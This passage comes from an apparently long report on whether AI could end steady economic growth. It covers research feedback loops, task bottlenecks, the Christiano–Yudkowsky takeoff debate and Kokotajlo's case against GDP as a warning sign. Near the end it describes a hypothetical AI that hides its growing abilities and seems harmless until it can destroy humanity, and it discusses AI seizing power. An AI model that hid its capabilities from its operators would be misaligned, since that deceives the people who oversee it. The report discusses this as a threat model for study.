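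The model's condition for explosive growth combines all the feedback loops, so growth can explode even if each loop would die out alone. Suppose that 1% more software makes software progress 0.6% faster and chip progress 0.5% faster, and that 1% more chip technology makes chip progress 0.6% faster and software progress 0.5% faster. Neither field reaches the threshold of 1% by itself. But if both advance by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

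One paper's simple simulation, based on trends in AI, reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated but only 5% of research in other sectors is. This result depends on the equations continuing to hold as growth rises without limit, and on software research actually being fully automated. The paper finds that tasks which resist automation do not change the result if automation advances quickly enough.

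An earlier essay based on the same mathematical work, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are the authors' judgements, not measurements.

Data may also form a loop, because workers and machines leave records of how they did a job, and developers can use those records to train better machines. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find that this loop is powerful but slow if the stock of machines is fixed. The share of tasks that people do shrinks according to a power law. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, a share of 10% after ten years would fall to 1% only after a hundred. People would keep the remaining tasks because they could do them more cheaply than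 machines, even if machines were capable of them.

The slowness disappears once the economy can also buy more machines. Growth then explodes in finite time, even if tasks are poor substitutes, more data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Farboodi and colleagues point out that labour and capital need not be good substitutes at any point before the explosion. An elasticity of substitution below one in today's data, such as Nordhaus found for consumer goods, is therefore weak evidence against a later explosion.

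The model also allows for a long delay. A small core of industries that produce a lot of data may automate rapidly while most of the economy still depends on people. Overall growth could then stay steady for some time despite very rapid change in those industries.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

In Jones's equation, enough first-year students could always do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of improvement that the equation combines: capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research AI gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks.

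An explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the same set of tasks, and the tasks that still need human researchers limit progress. If only capability improves, developers must spread the same computing power over more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own return to research, and both returns must be above one.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from METR's time horizons and takes estimates of efficiency from other researchers. His central figures are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so the loop only just passes the threshold. Both are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.60–8.22 and 0.45–2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations he ran over this uncertainty. The 49% is not an overall probability of an explosion, because his model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments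 and for training new models, and either could hold progress back.

The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building an AI system. If research resources triple each year, roughly in line with recent growth in staff and chips, the first figure implies a return of about 0.4 and the second a return of about 2.1.

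Cunningham and colleagues examine how much current AI helps researchers, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

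A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9% instead of 15%, the loop has about 60% of the strength needed to reach the threshold. If it stayed at that strength, the sum in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, with k at 0.6, would be 2.5. AI progress would then be 2.5 times as fast as without the loop, but it would not accelerate by itself. Such a loop is compatible with steady growth at a higher rate.

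A stronger feedback loop might still accelerate growth only temporarily. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends when the process that AI cannot improve takes up nearly all the computing power.

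AI might get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Algorithms are easy to test, whereas many jobs depend on data that developers lack or on results that are hard to check. AI research could then accelerate while incomes kept growing at about the usual rate. This is one of the clearest ways that an intelligence explosion, at least a narrow one, could coincide with steady growth.

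### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues that machine intelligence is very unlikely to grow fast enough after that to produce an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad first argues that advocates of the singularity bear a heavy burden of proof. They often imagine machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and he thinks such a claim needs many excellent arguments, not a few suggestive ones. This is reasonable, but much less capable machines could end the 2% trend. Growth could reach 30% a year with machines that matched people and were cheap to copy. Thorstad sets aside the weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

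His next objection is that ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He thinks using AI researchers would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

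The models already account for ideas getting harder to find, through the parameter β, as Thorstad acknowledges of Davidson's and Roodman's work. Total research output can still rise if each discovery funds enough new researchers. Whether the feedback loop ends steady growth depends on whether the return to research, λ/β, is above one, and falling research productivity alone does not show whether it is.

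The semiconductor figures show that ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an explosion. If engineers doubled the capacity of chips every two years from 1971 to 2014, they achieved about 21 doublings. Their productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so they needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up the pace, which is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity, a return far above one. AI research may not have the same return.

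Thorstad also argues that progress will run into bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can be made arbitrarily fast and the rest can't, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. That limit holds as long as the remaining tenth stays fixed, but if developers later speed up nine-tenths of it, the limit rises to a hundred times. Davidson and colleagues rely on this possibility when they argue that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth, and Tadepalli's formula also allows for it. Jones and Christopher Tonetti study the whole economy by dividing it into tasks in a similar way. None of these models can show by mathematics alone how quickly the remaining tasks will be automated.

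## How bottlenecks can delay or prevent an explosion

An economy whose machines do most jobs very well can still grow slowly if people have to do the rest. Economists call an essential task that improves slowly a weak link. One source of the idea is Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

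Jones's 2026 essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* relies heavily on the idea of weak links. In one of his examples, a computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and nobody has made those decisions 100 million times faster. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only late, once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

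### What it is worth to perfect part of the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this idea. Their paper is a draft from March 2026, and they warn that the figures may change. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some group of tasks while everything else stayed the same. If the group accounts for a share s of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then

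output afterwards / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The formula is easiest to picture when σ is 0.5. Output is then like the number of jobs a worker can finish in a fixed time when the steps of each job must be done one after another. If a job takes 100 minutes and software accounts for 2 of them, making the software instant cuts the job to 98 minutes, so the worker finishes about 2% more jobs. For other values of σ below one, each task still adds a term to a sum, and output rises as the sum shrinks. A task's share of the sum equals its share of costs, so perfecting a group of tasks whose share of costs is s removes their terms and leaves 1 − s of the sum.

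Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely good software would make the country about 2% richer if σ is 0.5. Cognitive work here means anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assign half of that to cognitive tasks, so they take s to be one-third. With their preferred σ of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19%, although the draft gives 18%.

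| Share of costs that machines perfect | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One-half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |
| 95% | 111% | 261% | 1,900% | about 800,000% |

Conversable Economist also cites Jones's published essay for a gain of 19%, but in that case AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

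Much therefore depends on σ. The published estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are for substitution between capital and labour, and they range from about 0.3 to 0.7. The value for tasks should be lower, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by giving them more tasks to do. When tasks are poor substitutes, an input that becomes far more abundant earns a smaller share of income, and this seems to have happened with computers. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

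The formula understates the gain in one respect, because it leaves the remaining tasks unchanged and so assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing. If they could all move to the remaining human jobs and do them as well as the people already there, making cognitive work, a third of the economy, infinitely productive would still raise output by only about 48% at σ = 0.3. Retraining takes time, so the gain would probably start nearer 19% and grow as people moved into those jobs.

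### Why past automation left growth steady

Automating a task adds almost nothing to productivity at first, according to Jones and Tonetti. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it initially saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. At that rate, a machine's productivity relative to a worker's doubles in 20 years.

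People improve slowly on this measure because it leaves out education and better tools. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate today, without a computer, would probably not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

By their estimate, people did about 67% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 19% in 2023. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. However good those machines became, the tasks still left to people would have held back productivity. So past steady growth depended on firms continuing to move tasks to machines.

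### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop and run it at two speeds. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Firms then automate more tasks, including research, and output rises further.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
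| Growth of income per person | 2.5% in 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Level of income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first simulation, an extra 13% over 40 years is about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, which would be hard to detect amid recessions and recoveries.

The second simulation would end the 2% trend within a few years, but weak links slow it down too. An equation with the same strength of feedback but no weak links reaches infinity in about 23 years, whereas the simulation takes nearly 40. The simulation's dates are also too early, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year and the real economy has averaged less than that since. If machines throughout the economy do start to improve like computers, the simulated timeline would begin then rather than in 2020.

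Jones showed updated versions of both simulations in slides from May 2026. The slow one hardly changed. In the fast one, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth climbs to 13%.

### Three futures that look alike for 75 years

The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about these tasks in each simulation. In the simulation where AI continues past patterns, the three assumptions lead to very different long-run outcomes for the economy.

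| What happens to the last tasks | Where growth ends up |
|---|---|
| Machines take over every task by some date | Explosion |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Acceleration to about 19% a year |
| About 3% of tasks always need people | Stagnation at about 0.5% a year |

Jones and Tonetti assume that people themselves get better at their work at a rate of 0.5%. For the next 75 years, growth rises slowly on all three paths, and the paths are indistinguishable. They differ visibly only later, when the economy gets close enough to the last tasks.

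This undermines the argument that steady growth is evidence against a singularity. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks the three endings are equally likely. If growth then followed the first simulation for 75 years, she would have learned nothing about which ending was coming, because she would have expected that growth under all three. She could reasonably expect near-normal growth for the rest of her life and still give an eventual explosion a one-in-three chance.

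Steady growth would be some evidence about how fast an explosion would come. In the second simulation, growth passes 6% within ten years, so a decade of 2% growth would be strong evidence against that simulation.

Jones and Tonetti built much of this resemblance into the model by fitting the same history in all three cases and changing only the tail of the curve that describes how hard each task is to automate. That choice is sound, because the historical record covers tasks that machines have already taken over and can't show whether the last 3% are just hard to automate or will always need people.

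The 19% long-run growth rate in the middle case is also very sensitive to Φ, which measures the combined strength of the feedback from ideas, automation and investment. The growth rate is Φ × n / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth, set at 1% a year. The calculated value of Φ is 0.95. At 0.90, long-run growth would be 9% a year, at 0.98 it would be 49%, and at 1 or above growth would explode. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely, so growth might explode even in the middle case.

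Low forecasts for the next decade could be right, and an explosion could still come in the next century. At the cautious end of the range, Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. If income rose in step with productivity, after a decade AI would add less than $900 to an annual income of $85,000 by Acemoglu's estimate, and about $6,100 by Aghion and Bunel's. In the first simulation, income is only 3% above trend in 2040, an average boost of about 0.15 points a year.

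### Whether tasks will remain poor substitutes

Economists and AI researchers were arguing about bottlenecks before this model existed. In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and the research group Epoch, put the chance of such growth at 65%. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, put it at 10% to 20%.

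Besiroglu argued that bottlenecks would have to be very large to prevent an explosion. Even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, he thought AI could raise output tenfold to a hundredfold, because firms could add digital workers almost at will and people could concentrate on that quarter.

In a simple case of Jones and Tonetti's model, people concentrate on a quarter of their former tasks and have unlimited help with the others. The most they can produce then rises by a factor of 4^(1/(1−σ)), which is about 7 when σ is 0.3, 16 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.7. Besiroglu's range therefore requires a σ of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, higher than Jones and Tonetti think likely. But even with σ at 0.3, growth could be explosive by the debaters' definition if machines took over three-quarters of the tasks within a decade, because growth of 20% a year for ten years multiplies income only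 about sixfold. If they took 50 years, the same sevenfold gain would mean growth of about 4% a year, so the pace of automation matters at least as much as σ.

Besiroglu also thought that bottlenecks might make an explosion more sudden, because removing the last of them would release the productivity they had held back. The same formula supports this. With σ at 0.3, cutting people's share of tasks from 100% to 99% raises the limit on output by 1.4%, while cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the limit 2.7-fold, even though machines take over the same number of tasks in each case. A long period of ordinary growth could therefore be the early part of a very abrupt change.

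The measured elasticity reflects how people have organised production so far, and AI might change that. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks never changes. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor. But firms sometimes eliminate a task, as when a shop that sells only online needs no cashiers. If AI found many such shortcuts, weak links would matter less than the historical estimates imply. However, new methods can also create new essential tasks, and Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are poor substitutes, adding one can easily lower output.

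Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a growth economist would have recognised every part of the model ten years ago. In the model, ideas improve machines at all tasks at once, but in practice firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, where success is most profitable. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. And it has no digital workers, which firms could add through investment and which might directly relieve the shortage of human labour.

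Clancy had already answered the point about directing research at bottlenecks. Firms have always had an incentive to do this, and it has grown with wages. They spend far more on research than they did a century ago, yet growth has not picked up. This is a good answer as long as people do the research, but it is weaker if the AI that makes a bottleneck profitable to remove can also do the research needed to remove it.

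Coey concedes that extensions are far easier to suggest than to build. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues have built one with several kinds of research, and found that tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. The question is then how quickly those tasks can be automated.

### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy expects the bottlenecks to disappear slowly. He imagines "a billion little bottlenecks" that differ by industry, rather than one great obstacle, and suspects that he has missed many because only people who work in those industries can see them.

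Some bottlenecks are physical. Most jobs involve handling physical objects, and robots may lack the dexterity, raw materials or training data. A robot might have to learn a trade as slowly as a human apprentice because the work generates examples only at that pace. Crops take a season to grow and diseases take years to progress, no matter how intelligent the researcher is. Other bottlenecks come from what people want and allow. Audiences still pay to see live musicians even though they could listen to excellent recordings. Drug companies need clinical trials, builders need planning permission, and lawyers and plumbers need licences. Some extra intelligence would also go into contests that add little to output, such as rival firms fighting over patents.

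Besiroglu took the delays in research most seriously and thought AI could shorten them. Engineers who now launch one rocket, watch it explode and spend a year on the next design could instead launch dozens of designs at about the same time. A society held back by slow experiments would gladly accept the waste. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and better experimental design could yield more information from the rest. He considered a raw material a serious limit only if the economy needs it, no technology can replace it, and even a huge effort cannot increase the supply about tenfold. He was less sure about regulation. He thought governments might slow AI considerably, but the money at stake would give people enormous incentives to get around the rules.

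Clancy replied that most of these answers were speculative and that explosive growth needs nearly all of them to be right. He also expected industries without bottlenecks to become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, as in Baumol's cost disease.

Clancy's argument from many obstacles is strongest against a sudden explosion. If industries clear their bottlenecks at different times, total growth will be smooth, just as separate inventions have added up to a smooth trend. The argument is weaker as a case for permanent 2% growth, since he thinks people might eventually overcome most of the obstacles he lists. By the end, he and Besiroglu were closer than their first estimates suggest. Besiroglu allowed that any probability of an explosion from 25% to 75% was reasonable, and Clancy agreed that advanced AI would probably speed up growth. Clancy proposed that they meet again when GDP per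 person had tripled, which takes 55 years at 2% a year and six years at 20%.

### How Jones and Tonetti measured automation

Official statistics record wages, investment and output, but not the share of tasks that machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature for this share, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed the essential tasks in each sector and estimated how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade.

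In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. If firms had automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the smallest lead for machines that fits the data would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the evidence that automation drove most past growth would nearly vanish. By their approximate formula, Φ would drop to about 0.6, and growth in the middle case would settle at a little over 1% a year instead of 19%.

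Another problem is that their instructions limited ChatGPT's lists for the car industry to tasks that people already performed in 1950. This leaves out newer human work, so it may exaggerate how much of the industry has been automated. In the same instructions, they asked for the fraction of *farms* that have automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version.

Some of the results changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti wrote that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all later productivity growth, but the March draft puts the share at 87%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation, possibly using a different definition. The forecast for 2060 fell from 19% above trend to 13%. These changes don't alter the qualitative result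 that growth accelerates slowly at first, but the dates and the eventual growth rates deserve little confidence.

### Whether AI will keep to the old pace

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He attributes nearly all of the disagreement to robots. He thinks machines that can do general physical work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030, and that the slow simulation implies they will arrive in the 2040s or later. He argues that once human labour is no longer the weak link, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering, and something else, such as energy, would limit growth.

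Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He relies partly on METR's finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, a trend he expects to extend to physical work. This is doubtful because METR's tasks take place on computers, and rewiring an old building presents different problems. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 driverless race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

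Bayesian Investor is more convincing when he says that the historical data cannot show whether AI has broken the pattern. Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them. Their finding that automation brings no immediate gain also assumes that machines become competitive gradually. If an AI system suddenly appeared that could do a job for a tenth of the wage, firms would gain as soon as they adopted it.

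Jones and Tonetti regard the slow and fast simulations as extremes and expect something between them. Jones believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but that this will take thirty years rather than five.

Jones also warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. AI has to improve nearly every essential task to make everyone much richer, but a criminal needs to break only one to do serious damage. His example is someone who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Bottlenecks could therefore hold growth near 2% for decades, and living standards could still collapse suddenly.

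## Whether the economy would speed up before an AI takeoff

Jones's warning is compatible with an economy that grows at its usual pace until something goes badly wrong, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expects. Christiano expects the economy to speed up dramatically in the years before AI reaches its full power. If he is right, growth should rise above its 2% trend before a singularity, and steady growth is a sign that the singularity is still some years away. Steady growth is no reassurance if Yudkowsky is right, because it could continue until the day disaster strikes.

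### Christiano's case for an early acceleration

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would be nearly as useful, so people would put it to work and output would grow nearly as fast. The same reasoning applies to each earlier version, so the economy should speed up in stages as AI improves.

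The profit motive is one reason to expect the economy to speed up before an AI takeoff. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform the economy. That earlier company would have made enormous profits for six months, and Christiano expects investors to take such an opportunity.

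Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. The four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, and the one-year doubling requires 100%. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The fastest doubling in Christiano's historical list took 15 years, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

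### Yudkowsky's case for an ordinary economy until the end

Yudkowsky wrote an exasperated commentary on the essay in 2021 and then argued with its author in an online chat. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about nearly every step. Yudkowsky mainly expects the world economy to go on growing by about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". (Christiano corrected the 5%, since the world economy was growing by 3–4%.)

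He gives several reasons why weaker AI might not noticeably raise economic output, including regulation. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but a company needs years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add very little. AI that could build houses would not help where building them is illegal. He suggests that the company whose AI ends the world will also have the technology for a true self-driving car, but that regulators will still be a few years from approving it.

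Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment have plenty of room for improvement, and that the whole world is unlikely to forbid improving them. Yudkowsky answered that governments copy each other's mistakes very closely. For example, the whole developed world rejects open borders, although he thinks opening them would help to double world output.

Another reason the economy might not speed up first is that a technology can have 95% of the parts of a later one but almost none of its effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas AI companies will select their products for usefulness at every stage. Astral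 Codex Ten compares chimpanzees to a company with brilliant products but no sales department. Its sales would jump once it set one up, but few companies that care about profit make this mistake.

Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, which behaves completely differently depending on whether each neutron triggers an average of 0.999 or 1.001 others. If each improvement in AI triggers an average of k others, the chain-reaction formula given earlier implies that one improvement leads to 10 in total when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k rises slowly, AI progress becomes very fast before k reaches 1, as Christiano expects, but a single discovery that takes k from 0.6 to 1.1 would skip this stage. The comparison therefore supports Yudkowsky only if AI improves in large steps near the threshold.

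Finally, an AI might hide what it can do. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, so its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. Output would then grow more slowly than the technology allowed, until the AI no longer needed to pretend. This argument requires an AI that is already planning against its operators, which is a stronger assumption than the regulation argument's assumption that governments will keep behaving as they do now.

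Christiano did think a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people at first refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started.

### Where the two views differ

Both men combine ordinary growth now with radical change later, so each holds a version of the two expectations this report compares.

| Period | Christiano's slow takeoff | Yudkowsky's main expectation |
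|---|---|---|
| Now | Growth near its trend | Growth near its trend |
| Last few years before the most powerful AI | Output doubles within four years | Growth near its trend |
| Afterwards | Output doubles within a year, and then faster | Everyone is dead |

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the economy would speed up before an AI takeoff. Christiano suggested a bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom", which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that AI-driven growth of 10% would look like the start of what Christiano forecast. They didn't settle the terms.

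### An example with human and AI output

In a comment on the blog post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano used a simple calculation to show how close the two views can come. The post argues that AI could improve for years without much effect on the economy, because its share of output would start out so small.

Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. The table also gives a version in which AI and people are more productive together than apart, where total output is (√human + √AI)², an elasticity of substitution of 2.

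| Year | AI output | Total, perfect substitutes | Growth | Total, elasticity of 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | | 1.23 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% | 1.42 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% | 1.78 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% | 2.49 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 4.00 | 61% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% | 7.46 | 87% |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | 150% | 16.00 | 114% |

With perfect substitutes, total output goes from 1.01 to 2 in four years and then from 2 to 4 in one. The first step falls just short of a doubling, but a little growth in human output would close the gap. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, yet AI adds only 2% to output in year 1. An economist could reasonably have gone on expecting normal growth until about three years before output doubled in a single year.

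The result depends on how fast AI output grows. If it quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output is from 1.5 to 3, and total output rises by only about half in the four years before that, which makes the takeoff fast. If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, total output nearly triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff is therefore close to threefold annual growth in AI output, and Christiano thought AI output was already growing faster than that.

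He still expected the real takeoff to be slower than this model implies, mainly because AI and people are complements to some degree. In the version with an elasticity of 2, output roughly quadruples in the four years before the first year in which it doubles. Growth rises earlier and more gradually because even a small amount of AI makes people's work more valuable.

When AI and people are much stronger complements, the takeoff may not happen. If they each do half of the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output can never double, however fast AI improves, because the tasks people do limit output. Output can take off only if AI also takes over those tasks.

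Christiano listed other forces on both sides. Companies can't add chips as fast as they can copy software, and investment in AI may slow once it is very large. But AI systems may devote a far larger share of their work to AI research than people do. If half of all AI output went into improving AI, progress would speed up when AI matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched billions.

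He gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance when he wrote the essay and later raised this to 40–50%. Nearly all of that probability is on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, where output might double over five years before it doubles in one. He gives less than 10% to the kind of abrupt jump Yudkowsky has in mind.

### How an intelligence explosion could stay inside laboratories

Economic output reflects AI only after people put it to use. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that two definitions of takeoff can therefore give different results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence, while Christiano defines it by the growth of output. If AI improved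 very quickly inside laboratories before anyone deployed it, takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition but would not yet have begun by Christiano's.

A software-only intelligence explosion could happen in this order:

1. A company trains an AI that can do most AI research.
2. It runs many copies on the chips it already owns, so it needs no new factories, customers or permits.
3. The copies improve the software, which makes them better researchers, and they repeat the process.
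4. The company keeps its newest systems to itself, because it is still testing them or because its chips are worth more in research than in serving customers.
5. Other firms get access, reorganise their work around the new systems and finally produce more.

GDP would barely change until the last step. In Li and colleagues' illustration, software research took about 17 months to grow to infinity. Statisticians would publish five or six quarterly GDP figures in that time, and all of them could look normal.

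Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), he gives probabilities for how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He assumes that AI will reach that point by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% | Tasks in the world economy | Tasks in AI research |
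|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The times are shorter for the wider economy because AI will already be speeding up its own development by the time it can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. Davidson counts tasks that firms could readily automate, and firms would need more time to automate them. If he is right that there is an even chance of AI going from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in less than three years, there may be little time for the economy to double over four years before AI reaches that point.

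An early acceleration is more likely if either of two objections is right. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence, because limits on chips, data or theoretical insights would slow progress. Firms would then have time to use the weaker systems. Christiano argues that nobody can get far ahead in an industry that has already invested trillions. If one company's system could take off in a day, another company would have had a system years earlier that could take off in a month.

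Yudkowsky answers that important prototypes often come from outside the main line of investment. The Wright brothers, for example, spent very little compared with everyone else developing ways to travel. But training a leading AI system now takes enormous computing power, so a cheap prototype from an unexpected direction is less likely than it was in 2021. The large companies could still keep a fast-improving system in-house.

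### Kokotajlo's argument against dating a takeoff by GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that world output is a poor guide to what he thinks matters most about AI, which is when people lose most of their ability to reduce its risks. This point of no return could come well before any disaster, for example when a company deploys a dangerous system that nobody will be able to remove.

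Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but the two may come from different advances, which may take different amounts of time to have their effects. Suppose that AI able to speed up growth arrives in 2030 and firms need five years to adopt it, while AI able to seize power arrives in 2032 and takes one year to have its effect. The point of no return would then come in 2033 and growth would speed up in 2035, even though the technology for growth came first.

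Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. It was already fairly clear whose power would shape the world, yet world output was still close to its old path and did not clearly accelerate until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy. One weakness is that the conquests took two centuries, so people who watched ships and armies had plenty of warning, even without a change in output.

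Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not convinced. Christiano thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than past products, so they could deploy each system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Another reader objected that slow adoption gives no reason to expect sudden progress in AI, since AI could improve gradually while the economy stayed the same. This objection is right, so Kokotajlo's argument supports only part of Yudkowsky's view.

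One person who replied to Kokotajlo suggested watching the share prices of AI companies, which could rise before output does because investors pay for future profits. But share prices can also rise without a later rise in output. Yudkowsky pointed out that the values of Tesla and Bitcoin soared without much effect on housing or steel production.

Kokotajlo grants that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. His argument is a reason not to rely on output as a warning sign, but output is still a natural measure of living standards.

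### Precedents for a fast takeoff

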